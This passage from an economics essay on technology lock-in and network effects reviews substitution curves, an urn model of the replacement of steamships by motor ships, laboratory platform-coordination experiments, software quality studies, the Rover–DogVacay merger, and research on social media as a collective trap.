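where f is the new technology's share, t₀ is the year in which it reaches one half, and α sets the speed. The odds in favour of the new technology, f/(1 − f), grow at the same rate every year, so their logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. If 2α is 0.1, the odds grow by about 10% a year and the new technology takes 44 years to go from 10% to 90%. The seventeen substitutions mentioned earlier followed such lines closely.

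A straight line is evidence about network effects because, in the model of a fixed population of plants described earlier, a technology produces exactly this curve when its growth is proportional to its number of users. If growth is proportional to the square of the number of users, the odds grow faster as the technology spreads. The table compares the two cases, with the speeds set equal at a share of one half. In the second case, the newcomer is twice as good as the old technology.

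| Newcomer's share | Yearly growth in its odds, proportional to users | Yearly growth in its odds, proportional to users squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −14% |
| 33% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% |

A constant rate from the first few per cent onwards therefore suggests that the newcomer's advantage did not depend much on how many people already used it. Fisher and Pry's cases included margarine for butter and detergent for soap, where a large network effect would be unlikely anyway. The same line would also result if the new product spread by imitation rather than merit, with each user converting others at a constant rate, for instance by word of mouth.

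The greater limitation is that Fisher and Pry's sample provides no evidence about old technologies that held on, because a technology nobody has displaced leaves no substitution curve. Substitutions that have started also don't always finish. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) used nuclear energy as the example of a new technology entering a market. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity reached about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%.

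The fit is less impressive than it looks. Each year's share is last year's plus a small change, so almost any smooth S-shaped curve will pass close to the data. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* makes a related statistical point, that ordinary least squares treats yearly observations as independent when they are not. The paper's alternatives to the Fisher–Pry curve include three other standard S-curves. Spinrad, in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, accepted that market substitution was well established but thought the theoretical basis for its logistic shape was not.

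### Motor ships and the urn

Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, tried to supply such a basis from increasing returns. They fitted the urn model to the replacement of steamships by motor ships in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain.

In Dosi and colleagues' urn model, each ball is a ship, and each new buyer asks three earlier buyers and follows the majority. Every year the model scraps a thirtieth of the original fleet, assuming that ships last thirty years, and adds enough new ships to match the fleet's recorded size. The fleet starts with its historical number of motor ships, but the choices of new buyers start from an even split between motor and steam. The researchers ran the model 80 times for each country and averaged the half of the runs in which motor ships won. They fitted one logistic curve to this average and another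 to the historical record, and found no significant difference between the two in any of the five countries.

This shows that a process with increasing returns can produce an S-curve, although the table above might suggest otherwise. It is weaker evidence that increasing returns drove the change. Failing to find a difference does not establish a match, particularly when the simulated paths vary widely. Throwing out the runs that steam won also removes the model's most distinctive prediction, that either technology could win. If the contest had been an independent coin toss in each country, the chance of motor ships winning all five would have been only 1 in 32.

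Motor ships had advantages that the model leaves out. According to a 1925 magazine article quoted by Dosi and colleagues, a motor ship burned 15 tons of fuel a day, compared with 30 for an oil-burning steamer of the same size, and could carry 20% more cargo.

Starting new buyers at 50–50 also leaves out how motor ships escaped steam's lock-in. If buyers had asked three owners from the existing fleet when motor ships made up 5% of it, fewer than one buyer in a hundred would have chosen a motor ship, and steam would have stayed dominant. The model begins after steam's lead has already stopped mattering to new buyers, and a theory of breakout has to explain how that happened.

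The study is most useful for its emphasis on finite time. Theorems about urns describe the limit, in which one technology has the whole market, but historians only observe finite periods. Diesel ships carried about a quarter of the world's sea trade in 1939, 27 years after the first ocean-going ship powered only by diesel. If every buyer in a fleet of constant size had ordered a motor ship from some year onwards, motor ships would still have needed 15 years to make up half the fleet, because owners keep ships for thirty years. During those 15 years most of the fleet would still have been steamships, although under the definition used here the industry would already have been locked in to motor ships.

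Motor ships also spread at different speeds across countries, which the limit cannot explain. Their share rose from 25% to 50% in 8 years in Finland, 10 in Belgium and 18 in Norway. Dosi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to fleet size, since Norway's fleet was 22 times as large as Belgium's. In the urn model, chance events average out in a large fleet, so it takes longer to leave an even split. When the stock is long-lived, a breakout can therefore go unnoticed for a decade or more, and a forecast that relies on the limit would correctly predict the winner but not when it would take over.

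### Markets of four people

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which technology is better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, ran what they believed to be the first experiment of this kind. Four people, split evenly into two types, repeatedly chose between two platforms. The types are like buyers and sellers, in that each person gains from meeting more people of the other type and loses a little from competing with their own.

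In Hossain and Morgan's laboratory experiment, each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform was open for the first five. After that, participants chose a platform again each period and paid nothing beyond its access fee. All 60 such markets tipped to a single platform, and it was never the inferior one, even when the inferior platform had opened first. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in actual markets.

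Escaping the worse platform was easier than the payoffs suggest. In one version, each person gets 7 after fees if all four use the worse platform and 9 if all four use the better one, while someone who moves alone gets 1. Once one seller has moved, however, a buyer gets 2 by staying and 7 by following. A single pioneer is therefore enough to make others want to move, whereas the 100-user example needed thirty. The pioneer gives up 6 a period while alone and gains 2 a period once everyone has moved, so with ten periods left, moving first is worthwhile if the others follow within two.

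Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) took the result as a reason to abandon the theory. Bozzo (2009) read the same paper and disagreed, because the experimental conditions did not really match those in David's story. He had a point, since nobody in these markets had learned to type, bought a machine or signed a contract. All that remained from the five periods of monopoly was participants' memory of which option everyone had used.

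Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, then showed that the result was fragile. With 108 students in Oslo, they first repeated the experiment using the original programs and payoffs and got the same result, with the better platform's share staying above 80% from the eighth period onwards. They then raised the payoff, from 8 to 19 after fees, for a person who is the only one of their type on the inferior platform when both people of the other type are there. Those two people get only 2 each and would get 7 by leaving, so this arrangement can't last, and in standard theory the change should make no difference.

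It made a very large one. The next table averages the results for individual markets in the last of the three rounds each group of students played, excluding the monopoly periods. All of these markets used the payoffs just described.

| Platform with the initial monopoly | Better platform's share, original payoffs | Better platform's share, one payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse platform | 93% | 24% |
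| Better platform | 99% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people repeat choices that have paid them well. Someone who has collected the large payoff, or seen the chance of it, keeps going back to the inferior platform. They compare this payoff to a high rent, such as the profit of the only filling station for a type of car. The table also shows that the head start mattered, contrary to Hossain and Morgan's finding. Across all of Heggedal and Helland's data, an inferior incumbent made people less likely to choose the better platform, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the raised ones.

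Even so, these failures were not lock-in, because the groups did not settle on either platform. With the raised payoff, 27% of choices in the final round differed from the same person's choice in the previous period, against 4% with the original payoffs. So neither experiment produced a stable, inferior winner, and their results differ on how reliably people find the better platform.

*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) is consistent with both. When the platforms differed mainly in quality, markets tipped to the more efficient one even though theory allowed the two to coexist. Heggedal and Helland point out one exception, when the better platform was also the riskier choice for someone unsure what the others would do. Its share then hovered between 50% and 60%.

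Switching costs make people more hesitant to switch. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* (Ballard and Boosey) describes an experiment in which two players try to find compatible platforms without knowing at first how to match. In theory, they should stay put while they are optimistic and switch more often as they grow pessimistic. The subjects broadly did so, but when they were pessimistic they switched less than the theory predicts.

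### From four people to a whole market

Group size probably explains much of the success in these experiments. In other laboratory games with a good and a bad equilibrium, coordination often fails. In the best-known example, from 1990, John Van Huyck and colleagues paid people according to the lowest effort anyone in their group had chosen. Groups of about fifteen quickly fell to the lowest level, while most fixed pairs reached the highest.

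In a small group, a lucky run can carry a challenger past its critical mass, much as it can in a small population of plants. Suppose that in each period everyone has a 20% chance of trying the better platform, independently of the others, and that the rest follow once 30% are on it. In a group of ten, at least three people will try it in the same period about one time in three, so the group has a 98% chance of switching within ten periods. In a group of 100, at least thirty people will try it in the same period about one time in ninety, and the chance of switching within ten periods is 11%. In a group of 1,000, that chance is practically zero.

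Real markets differ from the laboratory in other ways too, and not all of them favour lock-in. The students knew every payoff exactly and could change platform every few minutes, whereas a company that changes its accounting software has to retrain its staff. But the experiments barred all communication, while real markets have advertisers, reviewers and firms that gain from organising a switch. The experiments therefore show that a head start alone rarely traps a small, well-informed group, but they do not estimate how often large markets get trapped.

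### Quality and network size in software

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) used market data to study that question in *Does Quality Win?*. They collected yearly market shares for 19 kinds of product, mostly personal computer software, between 1982 and 1999. They measured the size of a product's network by adding up its market shares over the last three years, since users replaced or upgraded software about that often. Two raters scored each product's quality from 2 to 10 based on reviews in computer magazines.

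Market leaders kept their position for an average of 3.8 years, and one brand overtook another at least once in 17 of the 19 markets. Of the 34 times this happened, 23 were in the same year as a change in quality or in the years after one, and in seven more the overtaking brand had been better all along. Only four had no connection with quality. Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet, for example, overtook Lotus in reviews in 1989 and in sales in 1993, although Lotus had a large installed base.

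Each extra point of quality in the smaller brand's favour multiplied its yearly odds of taking the lead by about 1.4, while the relative size of the two networks had no statistically significant effect. Reviewers do not seem to have rated brands highly just because they were popular, since a brand's market share did not help to predict its quality the following year, although its quality did help to predict its later share.

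Tellis and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than network size and that network effects can even make a market more efficient. Their reasoning is that some buyers judge quality for themselves, and others copy them. The argument is sound only if there are enough such buyers. Suppose that a fraction z of buyers always choose the better product and the rest ask three existing users and follow the majority. The better product's share, x, then comes to rest where

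x = z + (1 − z)(3x² − 2x³).

If z is 5%, a better newcomer gets stuck at about 6% of the market. If z is more than one in nine, the newcomer takes the whole market. In this example, copying speeds up the better product's victory when z is above that threshold and prevents it when z is below.

Part of their case for quality also rests on its t-value being higher than that for network size, but a t-value measures how precisely the data determine an effect, not how large it is. One extra point in the reviews went with a gain of about 4 percentage points in market share that year, and there is no natural way to convert that point into an equivalent increase in network size.

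The choice of markets matters more because, as Ratchford (2009) notes in *Quality May Not Win*, the sample contains only products that somebody launched. Firms that expected to lose to the incumbent's network would have stayed out, so the sample omits them. Successful challengers also had help. Excel could read Lotus files, and computer makers installed some programs before sale.

Ratchford offers operating systems as a possible counterexample, since network effects should be strongest there. DOS and its successor Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than Macintosh or Linux. Tellis and colleagues treat PCs and Macintoshes as separate markets, so their data don't include competition between the two. The takeover they count is Windows replacing DOS, but Windows came from the same company and ran DOS programs. Their evidence is therefore strong for applications,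 where a rival could open the incumbent's files, but weak for operating systems.

Video game consoles are closer to that harder case, because games for one console do not run on another. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis for the American industry from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that both quality and network size affect market share, but found that the strength of each effect changed over the life of a console generation, so a single ranking of the two, such as the one by Tellis and colleagues, can't hold at every stage.

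### A merger as a test of network effects

Market shares alone can't easily show how much of a product's success comes from its network and how much from its other attractions. Platform Papers' *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects* gives the example of Amazon's Prime Day, when discounts bring more buyers and sellers to the site and increase trade. A clean measurement requires a network to grow suddenly for a reason unrelated to the product's other attractions.

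*Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022) examines the merger of two American websites for finding dog sitters. In March 2017 Rover, the largest, announced that it was buying its closest rival, DogVacay. Within four months it had closed DogVacay and invited the users to transfer their accounts. Dog owners want a sitter nearby, so each postcode area is a separate market. Before the merger, Rover's share of these markets ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. Its users gained many more potential partners where its share had been small, but little changed where it had been dominant. Farronato and colleagues compared areas where Rover had been small with similar areas where it had been dominant.

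They set out the trade-off in a short formula. Suppose users differ evenly in how much they prefer one platform to the other, Rover has share s, and a platform with share s gives each user a network benefit of v(s). The average user's gain from merging the two is then

v(1) − s·v(s) − (1 − s)·v(1 − s) − s(1 − s).

The first three terms are the gain from a larger network. The last term is the loss to people who preferred the platform that closed, where one unit is the loss to the most reluctant user from using the wrong platform. At an even split the loss is a quarter of a unit, so a merger helps only if the gain from doubling the network is larger than that.

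Bookings by Rover's existing customers rose by 26% in areas where Rover had held less than a fifth of the market, and by about 17% where it had held between a fifth and three-fifths. These customers searched more often, though each search was no more likely to succeed. Bookings by DogVacay's customers fell by at least 10% relative to those of Rover customers whose network had grown by the same amount, and many left altogether. The gains and losses cancelled out in the market as a whole. Where DogVacay had been the larger platform, total bookings may even have fallen by about 7.5%, though the statistical evidence for that is marginal.

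Closing DogVacay effectively banned one of two technologies, and some of its users left instead of moving to Rover, as users may after any ban. Customers who had a regular sitter were especially likely to leave, and more so if the sitter had not moved to Rover. Some of them presumably kept hiring the same sitter privately. This makes the result less relevant to markets such as ride-hailing, where customers don't expect to get the same driver twice.

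The data from before the merger are more informative about lock-in. Two incompatible networks with measurable network effects had coexisted for five years, which is consistent with the models of varied tastes. Rover's share averaged about 54%, and fewer than 4% of dog owners had ever booked on both sites. An early lead had only a small lasting effect, as Rover's share in 2016 was about 7% higher in areas where the first booking had been on Rover than elsewhere.

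### Users who would rather the product did not exist

Each of these studies uses a product's share or its number of bookings to measure how well it serves people. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues question that link in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). A person who leaves a social network still lives in a world where everyone else uses it, which is different from a world without the network. Valuations usually ask how much people would need to be paid to give up a product, so the answer includes compensation for being left out.

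In the 2023 version of their study, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students, with real money at stake, how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everybody, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everybody to leave Instagram. The TikTok figures imply that being the only one without it was $87 worse than nobody having it. The usual measure, based on what people want for leaving alone, therefore gives both platforms a positive value, but counting the harm to non-users makes the total negative.

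These users are stuck like the hundred users in the earlier example. The size of the payments also fits lock-in as defined here, since a small payment would not have moved the average student. This conflicts with the inference Tellis and colleagues draw from market shares, at least for products people use to keep up with one another. A spreadsheet that wins the market is probably a good one, but TikTok's large share among students does not show that they are better off with it.

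The study is less informative about competition between technologies because it measured how much students would pay for a platform to disappear, not whether they would move together to a better one. Students at one college also form an unusually close network in which staying off a platform is conspicuous, so older users whose friends are spread across several platforms may lose less by leaving on their own.
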